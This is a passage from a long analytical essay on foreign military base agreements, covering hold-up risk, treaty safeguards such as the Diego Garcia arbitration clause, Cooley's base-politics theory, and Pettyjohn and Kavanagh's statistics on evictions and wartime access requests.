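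The September 2026 agreement on Greenland likewise covers investment as well as bases. Broad clauses like these close the gap that the Chinese offers to Palau exposed, but the host gives up more. A government that can't build a fish-processing plant without a foreign security review has a real grievance, which the next prime minister will use to reopen the deal.

The state using the base mostly has to enforce a promise of exclusive access itself, by watching for violations and complaining about them. A naval base is easy to detect because satellites can see it, but a port company's undisclosed side agreement is harder to detect.

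### Arbitration and courts

Arbitration lets outsiders decide who broke the deal. Under the Diego Garcia treaty, five arbitrators in The Hague would decide whether Mauritius had valid grounds to terminate, and their decision would be final. Only Britain can start the case, so the tribunal mainly protects the base's user from wrongful eviction. This makes some sense, because Mauritius would already have given notice and Britain would be trying to save the treaty.

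Mauritius can terminate the Diego Garcia treaty only for non-payment or an armed attack on Mauritius, grounds narrow enough that a tribunal could probably apply them. The treaty excludes attacks made in lawful self-defence or with UN Security Council authorisation. An unpopular American war launched from Diego Garcia against another country would not give Mauritius the right to terminate.

A party that wins a case against a host may still not get the asset back. Djibouti lost repeatedly to DP World over the Doraleh terminal but has kept the terminal. Britain had a similar problem with Iceland, which had accepted in the 1961 agreement that the International Court of Justice (the UN's court for disputes between states) could hear a dispute over any wider fishing zone. Britain went to the court, which ruled in 1974 that Iceland could not unilaterally exclude British boats from its 50-mile zone.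 Iceland refused to take part in the case and ignored the ruling.

Rulings can matter even when they can't be enforced. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius and should end its administration of the Chagos Archipelago. The opinion wasn't binding, and Mauritius couldn't have enforced it anyway, but it made British control steadily more embarrassing. In 2022 a Conservative government that had rejected the opinion opened talks. In 2025 Britain agreed to give up sovereignty and to pay Mauritius more every fortnight, in the early years, than the £3 million it had given for the islands in 1965.

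Courts can help a weak host against a strong user, at least when the user cares about its reputation and the host can wait decades.

### Guarantees by other countries

A third country's promise to protect an agreement helps if that country is strong and wants the agreement to last, but it may have other aims, as happened in Cyprus. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the island's independence and territory, and Cyprus, Greece and Turkey promised to respect the British bases. In 1974 the military government in Greece backed a coup in Cyprus. Turkey then invaded, citing its rights as a guarantor, and has kept troops in the north ever since. Britain had forces on the island but did not fight Greece or Turkey.

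The guarantee failed to protect Cyprus, the weaker beneficiary, but the British bases came through the war intact. This was probably less because of the promise to respect them than because Turkey did not want to fight a NATO ally that had troops there.

Another risk is that the outside power gains a veto. The United States would operate most of the base on Diego Garcia and could send a representative to the Joint Commission, but it isn't a party to the treaty and made no promise to support it. It welcomed the deal in 2025, but in January 2026 Donald Trump called it "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY". The British bill to ratify the treaty ran out of time when the parliamentary session ended in May, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026).

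British Conservatives also opposed the treaty on legal grounds. Their amendment in the House of Lords asserted that ratification would breach a 1966 agreement between Britain and the United States, which provides that the territory shall remain under British sovereignty. Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026) argues that this misreads the purpose and context of the 1966 agreement. Whichever reading is correct, the dispute shows that an older base agreement can obstruct a new one. Mauritius negotiated with Britain for more than two years, and the 1966 agreement, to which it was never a party, helped delay the resulting treaty.

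The treaty is still not in force. Trump called it a "terrible deal" in September, and Britain began a review. allAfrica's *Navin Ramgoolam et Andy Burnham visent une feuille de route d'ici décembre* (2026) reports that Ramgoolam and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met at a Commonwealth summit in Antigua in early November and agreed to draw up a joint plan by December 2026. Burnham said he would work with both Mauritius and the United States. Le Mauricien's *Souveraineté et décolonisation* reports that Mauritius insists on taking part in any talks about the base.

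The Institute for Security Studies argues that Mauritius gave up its leverage over the Diego Garcia base by repeatedly promising that the base could stay. Mauritius may regain some as 2036 approaches, when the British-American arrangements for the island expire. Until then the Americans already have what they need, and the war with Iran has made them value the base more. Iran hit bases in the Gulf, but the missiles it fired at Diego Garcia in March 2026 missed.

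### Keeping the territory

Firms often deal with hold-up by buying the supplier. Williamson treated this as the natural answer when an asset is so specialised that no contract seems safe. A state with a base abroad can do something similar by owning the land under it.

When Cyprus became independent in 1960, Britain kept sovereignty over the two areas around its bases at Akrotiri and Dhekelia, which cover about 99 square miles, or 3% of the island. These areas are British territory with their own police and courts, so there is no lease that could expire or that a Cypriot government could end. The arrangement has lasted longer than most base leases, through a coup, an invasion and the partition of the island.

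Britain owns the land under its bases in Cyprus but still needs the Cypriot government's cooperation. The bases have relied on Cyprus for workers, roads and utilities, and a hostile government could make them very hard to run. Ownership also exposes Britain to the charge that the land is a remnant of empire. Cyprus supported Mauritius before the International Court of Justice in the Chagos case, and it has an obvious interest in the principle that a colonial power should not keep part of a colony's territory at independence.

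Britain kept ownership of the Chagos Archipelago, which left an independent Mauritius with no say over the base, but this remedy eventually failed. The arrangement suited the armed forces for half a century, though it was terrible for the islanders, who were expelled. By the time it signed the 2025 treaty, Britain had decided that a 99-year lease with an undisputed title was safer than ownership that most of the world rejected. It may have been right, because a lease gives the host something to lose if the arrangement ends. Mauritius got nothing from British ownership, so it had good reason to fight it.

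Under the Guantánamo Bay lease, Cuba keeps "ultimate sovereignty" while the United States has complete jurisdiction and control. The United States in effect owns the base and doesn't need to persuade anyone to let it stay. The arrangement is hard to recommend as a model because it requires a willingness to keep a garrison indefinitely in a country whose government wants it gone.

### When the user breaks the deal

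States that use foreign bases break their promises too, although hold-up theory treats the host as the opportunist, largely because the theory grew out of investors' worries. The Guantánamo lease allows coaling or naval stations "and for no other purpose", but the United States has held terrorism suspects there since 2002. Cuba has no tribunal where it can challenge this. In 2008 the United States acknowledged that it had used Diego Garcia for secret flights carrying terrorism suspects. British ministers had earlier assured Parliament, on American advice, that no such flights had taken place.

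In 2010 Palau signed an agreement with the United States on aid through 2024, but Congress didn't fund it in full until 2018. Palau kept its side of the bargain throughout. A larger or angrier host might have treated the eight-year delay as grounds to let another country's navy visit, and it would have been hard to call that opportunism.

The user can also hold up the host by threatening to close the base unless the rent comes down. This threat can work once a town has grown around the base or the government has borrowed against the rent, because the host can't take those investments elsewhere. The contract terms above do little to prevent this, since users drafted most of them to protect themselves from hosts that threaten eviction to raise the rent.

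### Fair reasons to reopen a deal

Some demands for new terms deserve consideration. Cuba accepted the American base as one of the conditions for ending a US military occupation, and Mauritius lost the Chagos Archipelago while it was still a colony. A government that signed in such circumstances has a better claim to a second negotiation than one that took competing bids and later regretted the result.

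Hosts also learn what other hosts are getting. Cooley and Nexon argue that faster information flows have made it harder for the United States to keep its bargains separate. A host that discovers its neighbour gets three times the rent for a similar runway may have been underpaid from the start. To the user, its demand for more looks identical to hold-up, and the worked example doesn't distinguish the two. One rough test is whether the host would have asked for the same terms before the user built anything, had it known then what it knows now.

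The Marshall Islands had the strongest case for reopening its deal. The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958, and the compact of 1986 settled all claims for $150 million. A tribunal set up under the settlement later awarded more than $2 billion in damages, which it had no money to pay. The settlement let the Marshall Islands ask Congress for more if new information made the original sum "manifestly inadequate". The country asked in 2000, and in 2005 the US government, in effect judging a claim against itself, advised Congress that the request didn't qualify.

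That clause was a sensible idea, but it let the payer decide. A scheduled review allows a host to pursue a fair claim without setting a deadline for the troops to leave, provided that someone other than the payer decides the claim. The Diego Garcia treaty has no such review of the price, and it includes the same sort of "full and final settlement" of all Mauritian claims over the archipelago. The Marshall Islands eventually got more in the 2024 renewal, including a $700 million trust fund partly for the communities harmed by the tests. By then China was courting Pacific states, and the United States badly wanted the compact renewed.

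## Who inside the host country is paid and who can object

A government that reopens a base agreement is often not the one that signed it. Dom Mintoff, who reopened Malta's 1964 deal with Britain, was leading the opposition when it was made. China's pact with Solomon Islands came into doubt only after a change of government in Honiara. The groups with a stake in a base include the host country's ruler, voters, army, base workers and perhaps a legislature with real power. Some of them get money from the base, while others only have to live with its noise. A foreign state that pays only some of these groups has to worry about whether the rest can undo the deal.

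Cooley's theory of these differences, set out in his 2008 book *Base Politics*, rests on two factors. The first is how much the ruler depends politically on the base agreement for money, weapons or foreign recognition. The second is how credible the country's institutions make its contracts, by making it hard for a leader to break a promise that earlier governments, courts and legislatures have accepted.

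### Autocracies, new democracies and settled ones

An autocrat can sign or cancel a base agreement quickly because nobody else has to agree. The theory predicts that the agreement will last as long as the ruler needs it. Franco needed American recognition when other countries were trying to isolate him, and the bases he granted in 1953 were still there when he died in 1975. But such an agreement may not outlast the regime. As Cooley notes, the United States lost Wheelus Air Base in Libya after Muammar Gaddafi took power in 1969, and its listening posts in northern Iran when the Shah fell in 1979.

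The theory predicts the most trouble in countries that are becoming democratic. New leaders owe the foreign power little, and their courts and parliaments are too new to hold them to earlier agreements. In *Party Politics and Base Politics*, Cooley and Hopkin give three reasons why parties in these countries campaign against bases. Many new parties compete for voters without firm loyalties, which rewards a hard line. Nationalism wins votes, and a foreign base is an easy target for it. Politicians can also argue that the old agreement is illegitimate because an unelected government negotiated it, often in secret.

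This last argument is often fair, which makes it awkward for the country using the base. Even the Carter administration, which had made human rights a priority, softened its criticism of the Philippine dictator Ferdinand Marcos when a base agreement came up for renewal in 1979. Opposition leaders in Thailand, Greece and South Korea won elections while linking American bases to American support for earlier dictatorships. A new leader has reason to challenge a dictator's contract, because honouring it can look like complicity and challenging it may bring votes and better terms.

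Cooley and Hopkin expect bases to fade as a political issue in a settled democracy. The main parties have reliable voters and expect to govern, so they have less to gain from a fight over them. An earlier elected government also approved the agreement, and breaking it would make the country's other promises less credible.

In 1986 Spain's Socialist prime minister, Felipe González, refused to let the United States use Spanish bases to bomb Libya, and a 1988 agreement cut the American force of about 12,000 by around 40%. Another Socialist, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, won the March 2004 election after campaigning against the Iraq war and immediately ordered Spanish troops home. Yet he let the Americans keep flying supply missions for that war from Spanish bases. American officials in Spain had prepared for him to ask them to stop and were surprised when he didn't.

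The contrast fits the theory, though the two decisions also differed in other ways. The Libya raid was a limited strike, the kind that Pettyjohn and Kavanagh found hosts most reluctant to support. Zapatero also inherited a permission from the previous government, and leaving it in place was easier than granting a new one.

Foreign bases also draw protests in settled democracies. In a 2009 review of Cooley's book, Daniel Aldrich recalled that more than 85,000 people demonstrated on the Japanese island of Okinawa in October 1995, after three American servicemen abducted and raped a 12-year-old girl. Okinawa has roughly 75% of the US military facilities in Japan but about 1% of the country's people. Its residents could embarrass the national government but couldn't outvote the rest of Japan, and the bases stayed.

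The line between a new democracy and a settled one is less clear. Cooley attributes Turkey's 2003 refusal to the weak institutions of a young democracy, with an inexperienced governing party and an army that reportedly wanted to embarrass it. But Turkey had held competitive elections since 1950, although the army had repeatedly intervened. If every democracy that refuses access counts as immature, no refusal can count against the prediction.

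Cooley and Hopkin use a stricter rule: a democracy is new until voters have returned an opposition party to power for a second, separate term. Spain met that standard only in 2004. Japan, where one party governed from 1955 to 1993, did not meet it for decades but was still a dependable host.

### The Philippine Senate's vote in 1991

In the Philippines, the legislature overruled a president who wanted American forces to stay. The United States had two very large bases there, Clark Air Base and the Subic Bay naval station, under an agreement due to end in 1991.

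*Barracks and barricades* (Brown and Dulay 2020) describes how Marcos, who ruled from 1965 to 1986, dragged out talks through the 1970s and rejected an offer in 1976 that was twice what he accepted in 1979. The 1979 deal returned 92% of the land at Clark to the Philippines. The dictator negotiated quickly only when he badly needed a deal. By 1983 a communist insurgency had become a serious military threat, and the next talks took less than two months.

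Mass protests drove Marcos out in 1986, and Corazon Aquino replaced him. She had earlier signed a statement calling for the bases to be removed, but in office she came to support them. The constitution written in her first year banned foreign bases after 1991 unless the Senate approved a treaty. In August 1991 her government signed a treaty that would have let the Americans withdraw gradually over ten years, in return for $203 million a year.

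Philippine negotiators first asked for $825 million, according to Brown and Dulay. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Promise and Perils of Foreign Bases* gives the demand as $1.2 billion a year. The two figures may come from different stages of the talks, but the final offer was less than a quarter of either.

The treaty needed 16 votes, two-thirds of the Senate. On 16 September 1991 it got 11, with 12 senators against.

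The Philippines stood to lose more than the $203 million. The CIA estimated that the bases' economic impact was about $500 million a year, or 1.5% of national income, and that they provided around 40,000 jobs. Another estimate was about twice as high. But by March 1990 fewer than 30% of Filipinos wanted the bases to stay beyond 1991. Public approval of the Senate rose by more than 35 percentage points after the vote. Joseph Estrada, a senator and former film star who had rallied the public against the bases, became vice-president in 1992 and president in 1998.

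All this fits Cooley's account of a new democracy rejecting a dictator's arrangements. Brown and Dulay think internal threats explain the timing better. The communist insurgents had lost half their strength by 1990, so most politicians no longer felt they needed American military help. Aquino did, because she had survived several coup attempts, and American jets had flown over the rebels' camps during the one in December 1989. The coup plotters were not threatening the senators, who were free to vote for the popular side.

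Others attribute the departure to declining American interest. The Cold War was ending, and in June 1991 Mount Pinatubo erupted and buried Clark in ash. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* says this made it easy for the Air Force to leave rather than pay a rising bill. The eruption may help explain why the final offer was so low. It doesn't explain the Philippine Senate's vote, because two months after the eruption the United States signed a treaty to keep forces in the country. A Pentagon official described the bases as "extremely desirable", though "not vital".

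The senators may also have rejected the treaty in the hope of a better offer, which never came. Brown and Dulay accept that both sides misjudged each other, but point out that Filipino leaders had always asked for a lot of money. With the insurgency fading and little on offer, the Philippines had less to lose by refusing, and the constitution had given the decision to senators who could gain votes by doing so. One case isn't enough to separate these causes, because they all emerged within five years of Marcos's fall.

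### Uzbekistan after the Andijan killings

In Uzbekistan, President Islam Karimov could decide alone whether to grant base access. Most of what the United States gave him for the use of the Karshi-Khanabad base went to his army and security services, which kept him in power. This arrangement suited an autocrat, but it did not keep the base open.

In May 2005 Uzbek forces fired on a crowd in the eastern city of Andijan. People there were protesting against the conviction of 23 businessmen, and armed men had broken into a prison. The government put the death toll at about 180, while human rights groups estimated 700 to 800. According to Cooley, American defence officials at NATO opposed a joint call for an international investigation. The secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, soon backed one publicly, and a group of senators asked whether the troops responsible had received American training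 or equipment.

Uzbekistan then restricted night and cargo flights and complained about payments and environmental damage. In July, after the refugee airlift, it gave the Americans notice to leave.

Uzbekistan's complaints included money, but there is little sign that more of it would have saved the base. In July 2004 the State Department cancelled $18 million in aid over human rights, but a month later the Pentagon awarded Uzbekistan $21 million in weapons and military assistance. Unlike Kyrgyzstan's government, Karimov didn't name a price for keeping the base. An international inquiry could have weakened his hold on power, and no plausible rent would have made up for that. Evicting the Americans also pleased Russia and China, which had just joined Uzbekistan and three other states in declaring that US bases in Central Asia should close.

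The eviction fits Cooley's prediction for an autocrat who no longer needs his foreign partner. It is weaker evidence that autocrats break contracts, because Karimov used the agreement's termination clause. An elected government could have used the same clause, but it would probably have had to defend the decision to a parliament and a press, whereas Karimov gave no official reason.

### Ecuador's ban and the way around it

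Ecuador let the United States fly anti-drug patrols from Manta under a ten-year agreement made in 1999. Rafael Correa won the presidency in 2006 after promising not to renew it, a new constitution banned foreign bases in 2008, and the Americans left in 2009. Ecuador let the agreement run its full term, even though unrest had forced two presidents from office since the signing. An unstable democracy can apparently keep an agreement it dislikes if the agreement is close to expiring.

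Daniel Noboa, who became president of Ecuador in 2023, wanted foreign bases back to help fight drug gangs. The constitution banned them, and changing it required a referendum. The Constitutional Court approved the proposal in August 2025, which allowed the vote to go ahead (Morales, *Corte Constitucional emite dictamen favorable a la reforma parcial*, 2025). On 16 November, 60.8% voted to keep the ban (International IDEA, *Ecuadorians vote ‘no’ in referendum and popular consultation*, 2025). Voting was compulsory, and turnout was above 80%.

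Some of those voters were probably rejecting Noboa rather than the bases, since all four of his proposals failed that day. But a larger share voted against the bases than against his two other constitutional amendments, which 58.3% and 53.7% opposed. His security argument also had some force, since Michigan Public (2025) reported that some Ecuadorian cities had murder rates among the highest in the world. Brown and Dulay's theory would predict more foreign access under such a threat, as Noboa wanted, but voters rejected the bases.

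American forces came to Ecuador anyway. La República's *Noboa niega que EE.UU tenga una base militar en Ecuador* (2026) explains that a status of forces agreement, in effect since 2024, allows temporary missions and gives American troops and contractors immunity. In June 2026 Noboa issued a decree that allowed more foreign cooperation and also promised immunity, according to the Russian state outlet RT en Español's *¿Carta blanca a EE.UU.?* (2026). The Straits Times' *Flight data, satellite images reveal growing US role at Ecuador air base* (2026) reports that by October, flight data and satellite images showed about 20 US military flights and new construction at the Taura air base, near Guayaquil.

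Mauricio Salazar, then head of Ecuador's air force, asked the joint command for rules to cover American activity at Taura, and two days later Noboa made his replacement official, according to Ecuadorinmediato's *Excomandante de la FAE pidió definir marco jurídico para cooperación* (2026). Martinez (2026), in *Ecuador Replaces Its Air Force Chief Two Days After a Leaked Memo*, dates the removal to 10 September and says the memo leaked days later. Salazar has warned that the American presence may be unconstitutional.

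Noboa answered in November that Taura "is not an American base, it is an Ecuadorian base". The Kyrgyz government had similarly relabelled the base at Manas. In Ecuador the label may not be enough, because voters also refused to let the government hand national installations to foreign forces, according to *No se trata de una invasión* (Morales, 2026). Salazar wanted to know whether hosting American missions legally amounts to handing over Taura.

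The Philippines found a firmer way around its own ban on foreign bases. In 2014 President Benigno Aquino III let American forces back into Philippine military bases through an executive agreement that he did not send to the Senate, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2016. American access at Taura depends on the goodwill of one president. His successor could stop the flights and cite the referendum as the reason, so it would be risky to build anything expensive there.

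### Paying a family and paying a treasury

A payment to a ruling family buys a quick decision because the family doesn't bear most of the cost. In the earlier bargaining example, hosting the base costs the country $10 million a year. If only $2 million of that falls on the ruler, a private payment of $3 million is enough to get his signature, while a government that cared about the whole country would want at least $10 million. The ruler also has no budget to publish and no legislature to persuade.

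When the ruler loses power, his successor inherits the full cost of 10 a year for hosting the base but gets none of the private money, so the successor gains by closing the base or demanding a proper rent. If the foreign state had instead been paying the treasury 55 a year, closing the base would leave the new government 45 a year worse off, since it would lose 55 in rent and save 10 in costs. The finance minister would have to replace that money even if the new president had campaigned against the base.

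President Akayev's family had profited from fuel sales to the Manas air base. After he fell from power, his successor demanded a far higher rent but let the Americans stay. When a leader whose family profits from a base loses power, the next government may therefore raise the price rather than evict the foreign forces. However, the closure of the Karshi-Khanabad base had also strengthened the new president's bargaining position.

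Paying the treasury isn't enough to make a base deal last. An autocrat may treat the state budget as his own, and the Philippine Senate rejected a base treaty in 1991 even though the $203 million offered would have been public money. A deal is more likely to last if the people who may govern next, including the opposition, have approved it. Public payments make their approval easier to get, because they can expect to spend some of the money.

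That approval takes time and may be refused. In 2003 Turkey's governing party leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, favoured letting American troops invade Iraq from Turkey, but he couldn't secure enough votes in parliament. A country that needs a runway next month may reasonably prefer to deal with a dictator. Cooley complains that the Pentagon tends to keep such arrangements long after the emergency, without asking whether it still needs the base.

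### Contracts for local firms

A country using a foreign base can also try to win over people living nearby by buying from local firms. In their Cato Institute paper, Joyce and Blankenship describe four schemes in which Congress let the Pentagon favour local suppliers, covering Iraq and Afghanistan from 2008, Central Asia from 2010, Djibouti from 2015 and all of Africa from 2017. In Djibouti the contracts included food, construction and internet services for Camp Lemonnier.

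Supporters expect the jobs to make the base popular, which should help it survive a change of government. Paying firms directly is also meant to keep the money away from corrupt officials.

Joyce and Blankenship found no evidence that the schemes deliver these benefits, but they also found that the US government had made little effort to check. The schemes could therefore still be working. The government's main database tracks which firms receive contracts, but not how many jobs the contracts create or whether they improve people's opinion of the base.

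The sums are large enough for people to notice. Between 2000 and 2015, US defence contracts of all kinds averaged 14.3% of GDP a year in Djibouti and 8.9% in Kyrgyzstan, compared with 0.017% in the median country. Contracts that the Pentagon deliberately steered to particular firms were a much smaller part of the total, at 1.3% of GDP in Kyrgyzstan and 3.7% in Greenland.

Manas closed despite all that spending, and so did Subic Bay, where the agreement had included preferences for local suppliers. The spending may have created goodwill among people who had too little influence over the decision. Workers in Olongapo, the town beside Subic Bay, had good reason to want the Americans to stay, but Philippine senators answer to a national electorate, and most of their voters had no job at stake. The Americans might still have left sooner without the local spending, so these closures don't prove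 that it had no effect.

A promise of local contracts also gives the host a grievance if the foreign state breaks it. The United States had agreed by treaty to favour Danish and Greenlandic firms at Thule, the Greenland base now called Pituffik, but the US Air Force inadvertently gave the main support contract to an American-owned company. A US appeals court ruled that the contract was binding despite the treaty, and China tried to use the dispute to invest more in Greenland.

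Money from local contracts can still reach the powerful, as it did through the Manas fuel companies. In Afghanistan, officials estimated that at least 10% of the Pentagon's spending on logistics contracts ended up with insurgents. The schemes also have opponents in the United States. In 2014, blind workers in Louisiana lost their jobs after the military decided to buy its mess trays under the Central Asian scheme, and Congress wrote an exception for such workers into the later African law.

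### Does the theory apply beyond American bases?

Cooley's book covers hosts of American forces, including Spain, the Philippines, South Korea, Turkey, Japan and the Central Asian states, so it offers little evidence about countries that never let the Americans in. The United States is also an unusual user of foreign bases because it promotes democracy abroad. A new democratic government can accuse it of hypocrisy for having backed a dictator, and a dictator may resent its criticism. The United States called for an investigation into the Andijan killings, which Russia and China would have been unlikely to do.

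Following one country over time partly answers this objection. Spain's location stayed the same while the country moved from dictatorship to new democracy to settled democracy, so geography can't explain why its treatment of the American bases changed. But the Cold War ended during the same period, and a Spanish government in 2004 had less reason to fear that a base would draw it into a nuclear war.

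Evidence from other countries that use foreign bases is mixed. Malta was a young democracy when Mintoff threw out his predecessor's agreement with Britain, much as the theory would predict. Russia's air base at Kant, in Kyrgyzstan, fits less well. It opened under Akayev in 2003 and survived the revolutions of 2005 and 2010, while the new governments reopened parts of the American deal at Manas.

The ruler's dependence on the country using the base may explain the difference. Every Kyrgyz government needed Russia, where hundreds of thousands of Kyrgyz worked, so none could easily risk evicting it. In a country where institutions don't constrain anyone, that dependence can keep a base open through a revolution even when the contract would not.

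## How often host states have withdrawn access

The disputes over Manas, Karshi-Khanabad and Subic Bay are well known because the Americans ended up leaving. Lease renewals get much less attention, so a list of famous cases makes foreign bases look less secure than they are. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh think Turkey's refusal to let US troops invade Iraq from its soil in 2003 and Kyrgyzstan's closure of Manas distorted the American debate in this way. To get a fairer picture, they compiled a list of challenges to US basing rights between 1945 and 2014, and another of more than a thousand requests to use foreign territory for particular operations.

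### Evictions, restrictions and higher prices

Pettyjohn and Kavanagh identified challenges to peacetime access by tracking what happened to base agreements. They ignored protests and angry speeches, which often lead to no change. They counted an *eviction* when a host ended an agreement early or let it lapse. They counted a *restriction* when a host gained a right to be consulted, shortened the lease, took over jurisdiction, banned some kinds of forces or reduced the number of troops or sites. They also recorded each time the United States had to pay more to stay. They left out changes that the United States made entirely by choice, such as closing a base it no longer needed.

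One study found 17 evictions, 57 restrictions and 38 price increases. In 18 cases, the United States paid more and got fewer rights. Hosts were therefore much more likely to change the terms than to expel the Americans.

| Period | All challenges | Per year | Evictions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1954–1969 | 36 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 1970–1990 | 49 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 1991–2000 | 8 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 2002–2014 | 19 | 1.5 | 5 |

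The number of challenges to access peaked at 49 late in the Cold War, with Greece, the Philippines, Portugal, Spain and Turkey accounting for 33 of them. The yearly rate was about the same as in the previous period, which was shorter.

Hosts evicted no troops in the 1980s, when they were demanding more money and tighter limits. Evictions made up about a quarter of all challenges to access after 2001, compared with 12% during the Cold War. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh suggest that the early postwar agreements gave the Americans so much that an unhappy host could take back a lot without evicting them, while newer agreements are so restrictive from the start that a host can do little except ask the troops to leave.

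Evictions were also rarely sudden. In five of the seven since the Cold War (the Philippines, Panama, Ecuador, Iraq and Kyrgyzstan), an agreement expired and the two governments did not extend or replace it. In a sixth, Uzbekistan used the termination clause in its agreement.

The seventh was Saudi Arabia in 2003, though it is doubtful that this was an eviction. *Overseas Military Bases* (Draeger 2012) describes a debate on both sides about whether the Americans would be allowed to stay and whether they wanted to. The Saudis had been restricting flights from Prince Sultan Air Base, and in 2002 the United States began preparing a replacement in Qatar. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh count the departure among the evictions but elsewhere describe it as an American decision.

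Host states that have withdrawn access in recent years have mostly done so when an agreement expired, so a foreign base is most at risk when its agreement is due for renewal.

### Which hosts evicted the Americans

Pettyjohn and Kavanagh agree with Cooley that settled democracies are the most reliable hosts, but they rank dictatorships, rather than countries becoming democratic, as the least reliable. They expect the most trouble from dictatorships that host a base mainly for money, and found that such hosts had revoked access completely more often than any other group.

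A count of evictions doesn't give the risk to a particular base, because it leaves out the years in which nothing happened. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh do not calculate a yearly rate, but they list examples of each kind of host with the dates of the relationship. Adding up those years gives a rough one:

| Relationship | Years of hosting in the examples | Evictions | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Transactional (mainly for compensation) | 205 | 9 | One every 23 years |
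| Mutual defence (a shared enemy) | 277 | 4 | One every 69 years |
| Enduring (elite support for the relationship) | 90 | 0 | None |

At the transactional rate, a base would have roughly a one in three chance of eviction within ten years. That is probably too high, because the examples include more than half of all the evictions but only some of the hosts that kept their bases open. They therefore overrepresent evictions, as the famous cases do. For instance, they leave out the Philippines under Marcos, although Pettyjohn and Kavanagh class it as a transactional host. Including the years from 1956 to 1986 would lower the rate to one eviction every 26 years.

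Hindsight may also exaggerate the contrast, since a country that kept asking for more rent would look transactional to a historian. But the difference in evictions is large, and the explanation is plausible. A host that wants the base for its own defence loses some protection when the troops leave, while one that wants money loses only income that someone else may replace.

### How often hosts said yes in a crisis

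The second list covers 402 American operations from 1945 to 2013, for which the United States made 1,126 formal requests to use another country's territory or airspace. Hosts granted 1,014 (90%) in full, restricted 57 and denied 55. A refusal sometimes made an operation longer or riskier but rarely stopped it.

The 90% includes many requests that hardly anyone would refuse. Just over 300 of the approvals were for disaster relief or humanitarian aid. Hosts were more cautious about fighting:

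| Operation | Granted | Restricted | Denied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Major combat | 96 | 18 | 10 |
| Limited punitive strike | 18 | 4 | 11 |

Together, these hosts granted 73% of the requests in full. That figure is a better starting point than 90% for a military planner judging whether bombers can take off.

Enduring partners granted 97% of requests in full. Transactional partners, which the United States was paying for bases, granted 81%, a lower share than the 91% granted by countries with no American presence in peacetime.

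The rent does not cover the risks of a new war, and a host that grants access in exchange for payment has no particular reason to want the operation to succeed. A country without a base can grant access for one operation, after which U.S. forces leave.

The evidence for the gap is weaker than the percentages suggest. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh ran a statistical test that controlled for the type of operation, the region and other differences. The odds of full approval were about 40% lower for transactional partners than for countries with no American presence, but the result passed only a lenient test of significance, and in a second version it failed even that. The safer conclusion is that paying for a base does not buy reliable help in a crisis. The host's level of democracy made no significant difference to its answer.

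#### Why a permanent base doesn't help

Countries with large permanent US bases granted 487 requests, and countries without them granted 527. These totals mean little by themselves because they depend on how often the United States asked. A statistical test found no significant difference between the two groups.

A government deciding whether to help in a war considers the risk of retaliation, its voters, and whether it supports the war. Hosting an American base has no consistent effect on any of these. The base can even discourage American officials from asking for help, because a controversial request might lead the host to end the lease.

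Among hosts that agreed to a request, those with a permanent base were almost twice as likely to let combat forces operate from their territory. At least 59% of the operations used a permanent base, because the fuel, equipment and staff were already there.

### Turkey's refusal in 2003

The United States had used Incirlik Air Base in southern Turkey for decades, and American aircraft had patrolled northern Iraq from there since the 1991 war. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it also asked to send about 62,000 troops through Turkey, including the Army's 4th Infantry Division, to open a northern front.

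The $6 billion on offer consisted of $2 billion in military aid and $4 billion in economic aid, which Turkey could use to secure $24 billion in loans. The US Treasury would also have provided $8.5 billion immediately, to cover the period before the loans arrived. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh classify Turkey as a transactional partner, so it should have been among the host states most likely to grant access in return for money.

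The Turkish government feared that a US invasion of Iraq would strengthen the Kurds in northern Iraq and encourage Kurdish separatists at home. Most of the public opposed the war, and the constitution gave parliament the decision on whether to admit US troops. On 1 March 2003, 264 members voted in favour and 250 against. Another 19 abstained, and because abstentions counted towards the total, the motion fell three votes short of a majority.

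The United States sent the division through Kuwait instead and invaded without a northern front from Turkey. It kept its presence at Incirlik because Turkey's parliament had refused one operation without changing the standing arrangement.

Turkey's refusal surprised many people in Washington, although Turkey denied or restricted 16 American requests in the period covered, more than any other country. In 2011 it reportedly asked for American drones at Incirlik to help it watch Kurdish militants in Iraq. Its attitude to the Kurds explains both the refusal and the request better than the price does.

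### Requests the United States never made

American officials sometimes avoided asking for access when they expected the request to cause trouble. In 1964 Air Force planners wanted to use Wheelus Air Base in Libya to rescue hostages in the Congo. The State Department was negotiating to extend the lease and feared that the request would endanger the extension or raise its price, so the rescuers went through Ascension Island, a British territory in the Atlantic, instead.

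During the Vietnam War, President Johnson was interested in flying B-52 bombers from the Philippines. His officials thought Marcos would agree, but only for a large payment and after a "long and bloody fight" in the Philippine Congress. They did not formally pursue the idea, partly because preparing the airfields would also have been expensive.

Pettyjohn and Kavanagh believe it was fairly uncommon for the United States not to ask for access because it expected a refusal. The overall approval rate would fall from 90% to 80% only if about 140 such cases were missing from the data, more than twice the number of recorded denials. For combat operations, 30 such cases would lower the rate of full approval from 73% to 61%.

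The data probably also miss many easy approvals, which would make refusals look more common than they are, because historians often mention requests to fly over a country only when it refuses. However, Pettyjohn and Kavanagh got much the same results when they excluded overflights.

A more serious limit is that all the requests came from the United States and all the evictions were of US forces. The United States can offer more protection and money than most countries, and few governments want to offend it, so its success rate may be unusually high. *The Politics of Foreign Military Bases* (Brown 2020) has the same limit, since its statistics cover US access from 1985 to 2015. Brown found that hosts were more willing to give access when they faced a foreign threat and less willing when they faced a low-level revolutionary movement, perhaps because hosting foreign forces would support accusations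 that the government was a foreign puppet.

### Niger and the French departures

Foreign bases in Africa have fared worse since 2014. In July 2023 soldiers overthrew the elected president of Niger, a large and very poor country on the southern edge of the Sahara. eNCA's *US military says withdrawal from Niger is complete* reports that more than 1,000 American troops were there. They flew drones against jihadist groups from a base near Agadez that had cost about $110 million to build.

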